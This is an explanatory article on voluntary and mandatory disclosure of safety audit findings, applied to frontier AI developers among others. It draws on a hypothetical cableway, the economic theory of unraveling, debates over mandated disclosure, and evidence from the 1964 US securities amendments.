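# Voluntary and mandatory disclosure of safety audit results

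## Safety audits and who sees their findings

In a safety audit, someone independent of a firm examines its products, premises or procedures against criteria fixed beforehand and writes a report. An audit by a public authority is usually called an inspection. Restaurants, mines, banks and nuclear power stations all undergo audits of some kind, and in the last few years so have some frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models. The audit findings are what the report records as right or wrong, and people can know that an audit took place without knowing its findings.

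A safety audit improves safety only if someone reads the findings and acts on them, for example by replacing a part, cancelling an order, raising an insurance premium or refusing to work a shift. In some industries the audited firm chooses who sees the findings. In others the law determines this, and it may require the findings to be disclosed to the public or to a regulator, or keep them confidential.

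### What makes an examination an audit

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC supply much of the vocabulary of auditing. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets stated requirements. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts, because otherwise an examiner could adjust them to fit the findings.

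The same vocabulary classifies examiners by their relation to the thing they examine: first party for the provider, second party for someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and third party for someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. A consultant who works under the firm's control counts as first party. Usage elsewhere is looser. ISO's quality-management definition, which appears in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*, allows a firm's own staff to perform an "internal audit" if they are not responsible for the activity they examine. The standards also differ on where government inspectors belong. ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect consumers as second parties, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. For disclosure, the most important distinction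 is whether the examiner is free of the firm's control. Even this can be unclear, since many outside auditors are paid by the firms they audit.

Suppose a company called Brackfell Cableway carries tourists up a mountain. Every spring, its own chief engineer inspects the line and reports to the board that all is well. This is a self-assessment, and it may be an excellent one, because the engineer knows the machinery better than any outsider. Outsiders still have reason to discount it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons in the case of AI developers. Close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, and commercial pressure can push safety staff to narrow the questions or sign off early.

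In a test, a laboratory pulls on a cabin door latch until it opens and records the force. Someone still has to decide whether the latch is strong enough and whether the other latches are like it. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Brackfell would file one with the authorities if a latch opened halfway up the mountain. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, according to *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

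For the audit, an outside engineer checks the cabins, maintenance log and test results against the national cableway code and talks to the mechanics. The engineer reports that the brakes meet the code, that three latches do not, and that nobody has checked a latch since March. The brake result is also a finding, because under the ISO definition in ERA's *Audit findings*, findings indicate conformity or nonconformity and can also record good practice.

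Passing an audit means meeting a particular standard. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance, whether a company follows its own safety rules, from adequacy, whether those rules are good enough. If the cableway code has no rule about high winds, Brackfell can pass its audit without a single fault and still be dangerous when the wind is high.

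### Four separate decisions

Someone who calls for mandatory safety audits may want any of four things, and a legislature can grant each of them without the others.

A duty to undergo a safety audit does not include a duty to disclose the result, and professional norms lean toward discretion. ISO lists confidentiality among its seven principles of auditing and treats distributing the report as a separate step. The working group that advised California on frontier AI also treated public transparency and third-party risk assessment as distinct tools, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

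Under confidential reporting, a firm must send its safety audit findings to a regulator, an insurer or a body of its peers, but not to the public. A regulator that receives the findings can order repairs, but everyone else has to trust it to do so.

Under mandatory disclosure, a law or binding rule requires the findings, or a defined part of them, to become public. That part may be as small as a letter grade. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm chooses whether, when and in what form to publish the findings. Both may include a remediation period, during which the firm can fix a fault before the finding about it is published.

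Finally, someone has to control redaction, the removal of passages before publication, usually to protect trade secrets or security. Whoever controls it can undo a duty to publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would let the company redact sensitive material on narrow grounds, never merely because a finding is unfavorable, and would have the evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

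Suppose the outside engineer has just delivered the report on Brackfell. The latches are equally bad in every row of this table.

| Regime | Must an audit happen? | Must the regulator get the findings? | Must the firm publish them? | Who controls redaction? | What a passenger learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's choice throughout | No | No | No | The firm | Whatever Brackfell cares to print |
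| Audit duty only | Yes | No | No | The firm | That Brackfell had an audit, like every other cableway |
| Confidential reporting | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody; the regulator reads it all | Nothing, unless the regulator closes the line |
| Publication, firm redacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | The firm | The brakes passed; one page is black |
| Publication, regulator redacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | The regulator | Three latches failed and nobody was checking them |
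| Publication only if an audit happens | No | No | Yes | The regulator | Possibly nothing |

The last row is less strict than it looks. If Brackfell must publish whatever an auditor finds but doesn't have to hire one, the easiest way to protect its reputation is to stop hiring auditors.

Leaving everything to the firm causes a different problem. Brackfell can publish its findings in good years and withhold them in bad ones, so anyone who judges cableways by their published reports will think them safer than they are. This distortion, called selection, arises whenever published findings differ from unpublished ones. It can start even before the audit, since companies that set their own timetable might, as Homewood and colleagues warn, commission a review only when the signs look favorable. Silence might still suggest that Brackfell's findings were bad. In the economic theory of unraveling,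 customers treat silence as bad news, which leads all but the worst firms to disclose.

### From silence to a detailed report

Whoever decides to publish audit findings must also decide how much to disclose. Homewood and colleagues arrive at the same four levels of disclosure as Charnock and colleagues, though the two groups write about slightly different exercises. Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" and reserve "audit" for something more formal.

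At the lowest level of disclosure, the public does not even learn that an audit took place. Only the company and perhaps a regulator see the findings, so outsiders get no assurance.

The next level of disclosure is a statement that an audit occurred, giving the firm, the purpose and the dates, and possibly the overall result. Technology companies commonly advertise certificates for SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two widely used information-security standards, but show the audit report only to people who sign a nondisclosure agreement. Nuclear plants may also announce a review by WANO, their international peer association, while the results stay confidential. Readers may take the fact of an audit for a good result, and Charnock and colleagues warn of a false sense of security.

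A summary report adds the scope, the main findings, the recommendations, and what the auditors could and could not access, but omits detailed supporting evidence. Who writes it matters a great deal, because a company that summarizes its own audit may be suspected of cherry-picking. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write it. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair.

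A detailed report also sets out methods, evidence and unresolved questions, and ideally what the firm plans to do about each fault and by when. Outside experts need this level of detail to disagree with the auditor on the merits. A detailed report also takes the longest to produce and contains the most material to argue over before release.

A company may disclose less about an audit than it promised. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that lets a company block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns the audit's purpose and dates. A company with such a clause has promised a full report but can release only those basic details if the findings are bad.

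Under tiered disclosure, readers get the same findings in different amounts of detail. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could see a lightly redacted version, and the public gets a standardized summary of scope, level of assurance and conclusions. At Brackfell, the regulator might read which cabins have the bad latches and who skipped the checks, while a tourist reads that three cabins are out of service.

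### Reasons to publish

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe the "action cycle" that publication relies on. People must see the information, understand it and change their choices because of it. The firm must then notice the change and respond by reducing the risk. If any step fails, disclosure mostly adds expense. The argument for publishing therefore depends largely on identifying people who might complete the cycle.

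Buyers can use a published safety audit to decide whether to go elsewhere. A tour operator that sends coaches to the Brackfell cableway, for example, has no cableway engineers, and the audit spares it from hiring some. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about businesses and agencies that want to use AI but cannot evaluate it themselves. Investors can factor the danger into what they will pay for a stake in the company, and insurers can factor it into their premiums. Insurers need data on a risk before they will cover it, and some have excluded harms from AI altogether. Workers, who are often nearer to the hazard than any customer, can press for repairs or refuse to ride in a cabin they think is unsafe.

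When a company discloses its audit findings, its rivals learn to check their own equipment for the same faults. They also get some evidence that the company is not saving money by skipping maintenance, which eases the pressure to skip it themselves. Homewood and colleagues think this evidence is especially valuable among AI developers, some of whom define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already released. Without credible information of this kind, a careless firm can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less.

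Some firms act before the press or public reacts. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it.

Publishing audit results also lets outsiders scrutinize auditors and regulators. An auditor who depends on a big client has a motive to go easy on it, and other experts can judge the audit only if they can see its methods and reasoning. If public reports list the same three faulty latches two years in a row, people will ask what the regulator did in between, which outsiders can't do when the reports are confidential.

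### Reasons for confidentiality

Auditors learn much of what they know from staff, so it is important that staff are candid. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Employees who expect the findings to be published have another reason to hold back. A mechanic, for example, may be vague about skipped checks if the local newspaper could report them.

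Lawyers have a similar worry, that a report showing managers knew of a danger and did not respond may help establish negligence in court. Publication makes such a report easy for a claimant to find, but the worry applies to unpublished reports too because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a court may compel disclosure of documents that the company shared privately with its evaluators.

Publishing a fault can also show people how to exploit it. This risk is slight for a faulty door latch but considerable for a hole in a bank's computer system or a way around an AI model's safeguards. It is the main argument for giving firms time to fix a fault before it is made public. A narrower concern is that a report detailed enough to be convincing may reveal trade secrets, such as a product's design, to competitors.

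Laypeople may misread audit findings. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job auditors do. A clean report on Brackfell does not guarantee that nothing will fall. People can also misjudge bad findings. Weil and colleagues observe that people may overreact to risks they feel little control over, such as flying, and underrate those they think they control. Findings also become outdated, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that for AI systems this may happen within days or weeks of the audit.

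Once firms disclose audit results, they may try to improve the published figures rather than safety itself. Hospitals that must disclose some aspects of patient safety but not others may let the unreported risks grow, or discourage the admission of high-risk patients. Published figures can therefore improve without any reduction in injuries, illness, failures or violations.

Where audits are voluntary, the firm can decline. Charnock and colleagues expect fuller publication to make developers less willing to host evaluators, so demanding detailed reports could leave the public with fewer audits.

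These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Protecting trade secrets justifies cutting some lines from a report. The need for time to make repairs justifies delaying publication only until the repairs are complete. The worry that readers will misunderstand the findings supports publishing a clearer summary at least as much as it supports withholding them. Concerns about candor and lawsuits are harder to accommodate, because a mechanic or company lawyer who knows that the findings will be published next year has much the same reason to keep quiet today.

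## What theory predicts when firms may stay silent

A law requiring firms to publish their audit findings would be unnecessary if firms published them anyway. Grossman (1981), writing about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both gave a reason to think they would. They argued that buyers assume whatever a seller withholds is unfavorable. This leads to unraveling, in which the firms with the best findings disclose them so that buyers don't assume worse, then the firms with the next-best findings do the same, and so on down to the worst.

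### How silence unravels

In a simple example, a hundred cableways, including Brackfell, have audit scores spread evenly from 0 (extremely dangerous) to 100 (faultless). Tour operators pay each cableway according to the score they think it has. Publishing a score costs nothing, nobody can forge one, and the tour operators know every cableway has one.

If all hundred cableways stay silent, the tour operators cannot tell them apart, so they treat each one as a 50, the average. Every cableway that scored above 50 does better by publishing its score, and does so. The ones still silent score between 0 and 50, and average 25. Once the tour operators work this out and treat silent cableways as a 25, every cableway between 25 and 50 does better by publishing. The score they assign to silent cableways then falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on.

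If every cableway below some score t stays silent, the silent ones average t/2. Customers would credit a cableway scoring just under t with t/2 if it stayed silent and almost t if it published, so it publishes, and the cutoff moves down. The cutoff stops moving only when t = t/2, which means t = 0. Every cableway publishes except the worst, whose score customers can infer anyway.

Unraveling requires that publishing is free, that published scores are genuine, that customers know the firm has a score, and that they think through what its silence implies. It does not require honest firms or a regulator. An independent auditor can ensure only that the scores are genuine, and the other three conditions often fail.

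### Firms with something to lose, or nothing to publish

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary disclosure* (1983) analyzes what happens when publishing is costly. A cableway might have to pay lawyers to vet the report, or might give away a maintenance method that its rivals would like to copy. Suppose these costs amount to 10 points. A cableway at the cutoff t must now be indifferent between publishing, which brings it t − 10, and silence, which brings it t/2:

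t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

When publishing costs 10, cableways scoring below 20 stay silent, and tour operators correctly value a silent cableway at 10. A cableway scoring 16 would net only 6 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 10. If scores are spread evenly, the cutoff is twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. Redaction can therefore increase disclosure. If a cableway can black out its maintenance method, publishing costs it less and more cableways will publish, provided they don't also black out the findings.

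The tour operators in this example are right on average, but they cannot distinguish a cableway that scored 2 from one that scored 18, and those are the cableways passengers would most like to tell apart.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can persist even when publishing is free, if some firms have nothing to publish. Let p be the share of cableways that have never had an audit, and suppose that outsiders cannot tell which these are. Unaudited cableways are no better or worse than the rest, so they average 50. Among the audited ones, those below t keep their scores to themselves. They make up (1 − p) × t/100 of all cableways and average t/2. Tour operators value silence at the average across both groups, and at the cutoff this must equal t:

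t = [50p + (1 − p)(t/100)(t/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(t/100)]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)t² + 200pt − 10,000p = 0.

If half of the cableways have no audit, the equation becomes t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t, the score below which operators can stay silent, is −100 + √20,000, or about 41. If one fifth have none, it becomes t² + 50t − 2,500 = 0, and t is −25 + √3,125, or about 31. Even if only one in twenty has no audit, operators whose cableways score below about 18 can stay silent.

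Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe firms with bad results as riding on the coattails of firms that have no results. When half of the cableways are unaudited, one that scored 5 and stays silent is treated as if it had scored 41. This hurts the unaudited cableways, which are also treated as 41s although they would average 50. Their operators would like to prove that they are not hiding a bad report, but it is hard to prove that a document does not exist. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private certifier cannot prove this, whereas the state can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

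Operators lose this cover if the law requires every cableway to be audited and everyone knows it. Then p is zero and silence unravels again, even though no law requires publication. Passengers could therefore learn much more from an audit duty than that an audit took place, but only if they realise that a missing report probably means a poor result.

### Customers who are too trusting

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news. In its laboratory game, a sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, whereas unraveling would have led them to disclose nearly everything.

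The researchers also asked senders and receivers what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers understood the game less well than senders did. Without repeated feedback, they were not skeptical enough about withheld information, so it made sense for senders to withhold bad news.

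In the cableway example, suppose that half of the customers reason correctly and the other half always treat silence as a 50. The value of silence is then the average of t/2 and 50, where t is the score below which cableways stay silent. Setting this value equal to t gives a cutoff of about 33. The bottom third of cableways can therefore stay silent, even though publishing is free and every cableway has been audited. Their true average is about 17, so the customers who assume 50 overestimate them by about 33 points on average.

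People who read safety audits probably get very different amounts of feedback. An insurer that covers hundreds of cableways will eventually notice that those whose operators don't disclose their audit results have more accidents. A tourist rides up once and usually arrives safely, so they learn nothing about the latches.

Consumers seem to make the same mistake outside the laboratory. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015) cites evidence that audiences overestimate the quality of films that distributors withhold from critics until after release, but it gives more weight to Alan Mathios's study of salad dressing. Before a 1990 American law made nutrition labels compulsory, producers typically labeled low-fat dressings and left high-fat ones unlabeled. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, which should not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about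 unlabeled bottles.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) are less sure what caused the change in sales. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they suggest that tastes may already have been changing, partly because of advertising for low-fat food. That is a fair objection to the sales figures, but it doesn't affect Mathios's finding that the unlabeled dressings varied considerably in fat content. Under complete unraveling, the leaner ones among them would have had labels. Restaurants with poor hygiene grades and AI developers with unfavorable safety reviews face much the same choice about disclosure as the makers of those dressings.

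A VoxEU article about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a firm's silence means. A public register of completed audits would be one cheap way to do this. A customer who looked up Brackfell would see that it had an audit report and had decided not to show it to anyone.

### The incentive not to test

Compulsory publication prevents a firm from hiding a bad audit result, but the firm can still avoid having a result by not doing an audit. Polinsky and Shavell built their model around this problem.

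In the model, a firm does not know at first how much harm its product will do, but it can pay to find out. Some firms can test more cheaply than others. If publication is voluntary, a firm reveals good test results and keeps quiet about bad ones.

Firms gain more from testing when publication is voluntary than when it is mandatory. They can withhold a bad result, so testing is less risky. Customers are also suspicious of firms that publish nothing, so a firm has more to lose by having no good result to show. More firms therefore test. Some discover that their products are safer than average and announce it, which attracts customers who would not otherwise have bought them.

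This benefit can be larger or smaller than the harm done by hidden bad results, as Polinsky and Shavell show with two numerical examples. In both, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the other 10% value it at 7. The product costs nothing to make and does its buyer harm worth either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the other half. The examples differ only in how common the more harmful products are. Welfare is the customers' benefit minus the harm and the cost of testing.

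| | Harm is 4 for 80% of products, 6 for 20% | Harm is 4 for 25% of products, 6 for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm if publication is compulsory | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test to the firm if publication is voluntary | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Who tests if publication is compulsory | Firms that can test for 0.2 | Nobody |
| Who tests if publication is voluntary | Firms that can test for 0.2 | Firms that can test for 0.2 |
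| Welfare, compulsory publication | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Welfare, voluntary publication | 0.70 | 0.163 |
| Welfare, compulsory testing and publication | 0.38 | −0.225 |

When most products are relatively safe, the same firms test whether publication is voluntary or compulsory, so making it compulsory does not reduce the information produced. It also stops people who value the product at 5 from unknowingly buying one that causes them harm of 6. When most products are dangerous, a test under compulsory publication is worth 0.175 to the firm but costs at least 0.2, so no firm tests and the public learns nothing.

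Voluntary publication does only slightly better in the second example, 0.163 against 0.15. Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find an appealing general description of when each rule is better. Their result shows that compulsory publication can backfire, but not how often.

A government could also require firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if it could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to publish the results. The last row of the table, which is not in their paper but follows from their figures, shows why "perfectly" matters. If every firm must test, the average test costs 0.6, while the information is worth only 0.18 in the first example and 0.225 in the second. Requiring tests only from firms that can test cheaply would match the better of the two publication rules in each example, but the regulator in the model cannot identify those firms because it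 cannot observe their costs.

For safety audits, though, these figures understate the benefit of compulsion, because the model assumes that a test changes only who buys the product and never leads to repairs. If an audit prompts Brackfell to replace three latches, the benefit includes every accident that the new latches prevent. In the second example, compelling a firm to take the expensive test would be worthwhile if the resulting repairs were worth at least about 0.78, which is a low threshold for a machine that carries people over a ravine.

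A harder problem is that a regulator can compel only the tests it thinks of. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A manufacturer that must publish whatever it learns has a good reason to run only the required tests.

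Mandatory audits stop a firm from refusing to look for safety problems, but the firm still has reason to look no harder than it must. How much of this problem remains depends on who sets the audit's scope. An auditor who is free to investigate a suspicious noise in the brakes will learn things that the firm could avoid learning by keeping to a checklist.

### When someone else gets hurt

The discussion so far covers cases where customers avoid dangerous products because they themselves would be hurt. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, danger reduces demand only to the extent that buyers expect to bear the losses themselves. If most of the harm falls on other people, a dangerous product can sell well even when buyers have perfect information.

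Suppose that each unit of a product does harm worth 6, that a repair would reduce this to 4, and that buyers bear a quarter of the harm while bystanders bear the rest. The audit is thorough, the firm publishes it in full, and every customer reads it. The repair reduces a buyer's expected loss from 1.5 to 1, so buyers will pay 0.5 more for the repaired product. If the repair costs 1 per unit, the firm has no commercial reason to make it, even though it would prevent harm worth 2. A customer who values the unrepaired product at 5 will still pay up to 3.5 for it, although the total harm of 6 exceeds that value.

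If bystanders bear all of the harm, the firm loses no customers over a terrible audit. Customers also have no reason to penalize silence, so unraveling never starts. This problem could be severe with an AI model that is useful to its customers and also good at helping them defraud strangers.

Publication can still help if it reaches someone with power over the firm. Villagers living beneath a cableway can complain to the regulator, and an insurer that covers injuries on the ground can raise the firm's premium. Villagers and insurers can thus complete Weil and colleagues' action cycle when buyers have little reason to.

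Liability law can also make the firm care about the harm it causes. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice between compulsory and voluntary publication then makes no difference to customers, because they know they will be compensated and the product's price reflects its danger. (Under negligence, where a careful firm pays nothing, their original results hold.) They consider only harm to customers, but the same reasoning extends to bystanders. If the firm had to compensate bystanders too, a repair that prevented harm worth 2 would be worth 2 to the firm. This requires a court that can trace the harm to the product and a firm that can afford to pay, and either condition could easily fail in a catastrophe.

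### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider object more generally that compulsory disclosure mostly doesn't work. They are referring to rules that require a knowledgeable party, such as a lender or a surgeon, to give standard information to a less knowledgeable one who has to make a choice.

Their evidence, mainly from credit, medicine and consumer contracts, is rather bleak. In one study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for complete informed decision-making. Another study found that about one in a thousand online shoppers scrolled through the fine print, and that the median reader spent 29 seconds on pages averaging more than 2,000 words. One software site promised $1,000 in its license agreement to a user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

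They argue that this failure is built into the method. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to identify the right problem and facts, firms have to present those facts properly, and people have to read, understand and use them. Many people would rather not make the decision. Each new notice also competes with the others for attention, and Bubb repeats the pair's count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the treasury almost nothing and lets them be seen to act. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

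The last part of that verdict matters most for safety. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of public report cards on health care providers, which resemble audit results more than a loan agreement does. The study found that providers did become reluctant to treat high-risk patients, and that outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest.

Much of the rest of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns non-experts. They exclude most securities disclosure from their argument because experts are its main users, and the same exclusion would cover many safety audits. A tourist is unlikely to study forty pages on cableway brakes, but the tour operator's insurer, a journalist or a rival's engineer might, and the tourist can benefit from what they do in response.

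Bubb, who reviewed the book in which the pair developed their argument, adds that disclosure can change behavior without teaching people much. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average calories per transaction fell by 6%. Surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts, but more customers named calories, health or nutrition as important to their choice. A large red letter on a cableway's ticket window might work the same way.

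He also doubts that markets would fill the gap if disclosure were no longer compulsory, because buyers often fail to treat silence as a bad sign. Fung, Graham and Weil, who also described the action cycle, drew on eighteen disclosure policies for a 2007 book. They judged six of the eight they examined most closely to be moderately or highly effective. Bubb suspects that this success rate is too high to be typical, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that mandatory disclosure always fails.

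The two sides differ most over what to do next. Ben-Shahar and Schneider want a presumption against mandated disclosure. Bubb would test each rule against the alternatives, and expects that many existing rules would fail. Restaurant hygiene grades, for example, seem to have worked better in some cities than in others. Bubb therefore wants to find out what the more successful cities did differently, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider take the variation as evidence that grading consistently is hard.

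Bubb's approach seems better for safety audits, because a letter grade, an engineer's report and a mortgage contract have little in common except that a law requires someone to disclose them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to work out which problems need meaningful regulation and what kind would help. Bubb concedes to these critics that when experts already know the right choice for most people, a direct requirement or ban will often work better than disclosure. Hardly anyone wants to ride in a cabin with a faulty door, so a regulator that knows about Brackfell's latches should order new ones, whether or not it also informs passengers.

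## Audited company accounts before and after US disclosure became compulsory

Theory does not predict how many firms would publish their audit findings voluntarily, but American company accounts provide some evidence. From 1934 to 1964, companies whose shares traded on a stock exchange had to publish audited accounts, while many large companies whose shares traded elsewhere did not have to. Congress then extended the requirement to most of these companies, and economists could see what happened to them.

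A financial audit works much like a safety audit. An outside accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules and reports whether they comply. Investors are better equipped than most audiences to use disclosed information, which is why Ben-Shahar and Schneider left securities disclosure out of their attack on mandated disclosure. If compulsory disclosure did not help investors, there would be little reason to expect it to help tourists.

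### The gap in the 1934 law

The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required exchange-listed companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and to file regular financial reports, including audited balance sheets and income statements. Companies also had to send shareholders detailed information before votes and report the shareholdings and trades of directors and other insiders.

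Other companies' shares traded "over the counter" (OTC), meaning dealers bought and sold them directly. From 1936 the first two duties also applied to OTC companies that made a substantial public offering of securities. An OTC company that made no such offering had none of the four duties, however large it was. The law professor Louis Loss thought this double standard arose "more by accident than by design" as Congress legislated piecemeal (quoted in Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005, *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*).

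The gap lasted three decades, partly because a 1949 bill to close it lost out in Congress to priorities such as the Korean War. In April 1963 the SEC released the first part of a critical study of the securities markets, and the Senate passed a bill within four months. Business groups complained about the cost, but the president of the American Stock Exchange put it at only $1,500 to $3,000 a year for most of the companies affected.

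The Securities Acts Amendments, which President Johnson signed in August 1964, extended all four duties to over-the-counter (OTC) companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders. The shareholder threshold later fell to 500. Roughly a third of OTC companies were large enough to be covered.

### What companies disclosed by choice

The SEC examined a random sample of over-the-counter securities in 1962. More than a quarter of the companies had issued no report on their finances or results that year. Most had issued a report, as the theory of unraveling would suggest, but companies disclosed much less about their managers. When they asked shareholders to vote for directors, 73% of the requests did not name the candidates and 95% did not report what managers were paid.

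The theory treats a firm as a single decision-maker that wants outsiders to value it highly. In practice, managers decide what to disclose, and a manager with an embarrassing salary may prefer not to disclose it, even if that lowers the share price.

Shareholders could also get accounts from private publishers such as Moody's, which printed them for nearly all of the larger over-the-counter companies, whether or not they filed with the SEC. But the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was about one percentage point wider for companies that did not file, after adjustment for share price. One possible reason is that investors could do little about false figures, since state courts generally did not let them sue an accountant for negligence unless they had dealt with the accountant directly. An audit report did not guarantee the genuine disclosures that unraveling requires.

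Many companies seem to have stayed off the exchanges deliberately. Among 1,033 OTC companies whose value Greenstone and colleagues could determine, 532 were worth more than the smallest quarter of exchange-listed companies, and 206 were worth more than the median listed company.

### Stigler, Benston and their critics

By 1964 economists were arguing about whether the SEC's rules helped investors. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from after the Second World War. He found little difference in average returns relative to the wider market, although returns on the later issues varied less. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that his data contained errors, that the later issues did better once these were corrected, and that the lower variation also counted in the SEC's favor.

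Stigler's broader view, as Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) summarize it, was that private contracts and the threat of litigation work better than further legislation. On this view, if a company withholds information, shareholders must value the information at less than it costs to provide. But lawsuits are an expensive way to get information, and perhaps no single shareholder owns enough of the company to make suing worthwhile.

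George Benston tested the effects of the 1934 law in a 1973 article. Before the law, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published balance sheets and used outside auditors, but a sizeable minority did not disclose their sales. Benston found no clear difference between the share-price movements of that minority and those of companies that had already disclosed sales. Friend and Randolph Westerfield objected that the law also required more of the companies in his comparison group.

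Both studies could miss a benefit common to all companies. Stigler compared new issues with a market that the SEC also regulated, and Benston compared two groups that were both subject to the 1934 law. The 1964 amendments make a better test because they changed the rules for some companies but not others.

### What happened to share prices after 1964

Greenstone and colleagues collected weekly prices for 1,196 OTC securities from the financial newspaper *Barron's*. They grouped the companies by how many of the four duties each already had and how many it would probably have under the new law. They based the groups on the companies' size and filing record before the law, because companies that later grew large enough to have to comply would tend to have had rising share prices anyway.

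| OTC group | Duties before | Expected duties after | Companies in January 1963 | Cumulative return above the risk-free rate, January 1963 to November 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, not filing | 0 | 4 | 240 | 55.9% |
| Large, already filing | 2 | 4 | 738 | 43.8% |
| Small, not filing | 0 | 0 | 124 | 38.0% |
| Small, already filing | 2 | 2 | 94 | 31.7% |

The companies that had to start disclosing the most did best. The researchers then compared them with exchange-listed companies of similar size and ratio of book value to market price, drawn from 1,915 whose disclosure duties did not change. The large non-filers did better by 7.8 percentage points, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

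The results change after adjustment for risk. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that a standard model does not predict. The model here uses movements in the whole market and the typical behavior of small, cheap or recently rising shares. On this measure, the large non-filers gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to the listed companies, depending on the method, and three of the five estimates were significant at the 5% level. Large companies that already filed gained between 1.9% and 8.4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

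A second test depends much less on the model. Companies first filed on different dates, largely because their financial years ended at different times, and the SEC announced each filing about 60 days later. During the ten weeks around the announcement, newly compliant companies had abnormal returns of about 0.35% a week, or 3.5% in total. This held for 145 companies that took on all four duties and for 417 that took on two. Their prices showed no unusual trend in the weeks before or after this period.

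The researchers also looked at the following year, when almost no new information about the law emerged. A flawed method might have found abnormal returns in that year too, but none of the 32 estimates was significant even at the 10% level.

Some evidence suggests that managers ran the companies differently. Between 1962 and 1966, profits at the large non-filers grew 35–44% more than at listed companies, relative to their initial market value. The non-filers' average sales growth was also far higher, though a few very fast-growing companies account for much of the gap. The difference in median sales growth was about 9 to 17 percentage points.

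Greenstone and colleagues estimate that shareholders gained $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars, but they cannot determine how much of this was a loss to insiders. For example, if disclosure makes a manager give up an office that costs the company $100,000 a year, shareholders gain $100,000 a year, and the effect on the share price is the same whatever the office was worth to the manager. If it was worth $100,000 to the manager, the whole gain is a transfer from the manager to shareholders. If it was worth $20,000, the company was wasting $80,000 a year and disclosure has stopped the waste.

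Allen Ferrell's 2004 study of the amendments found little difference between the returns of OTC and listed companies. It is a weak rebuttal because it did not separate companies that already filed from those that did not, and its data ended in January 1965, while companies were still making their first filings. A more serious limitation is that most of the large non-filers had given up chances to raise money or to trade on an exchange to avoid disclosure, so the effect on more willing companies could be larger or smaller.

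Shareholders may have had several reasons for not demanding disclosure, even if it was worth billions to them. In some companies, insiders may have held most of the shares. In others, a shareholder who organized a campaign would have borne the cost but shared the gain with everyone else. Greenstone and colleagues also describe a "disclosers' dilemma", in which each company benefits from disclosing if the others do, but prefers not to disclose if they don't. In that case, a law can give companies a benefit they would not have achieved separately.

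### Leaving instead of disclosing

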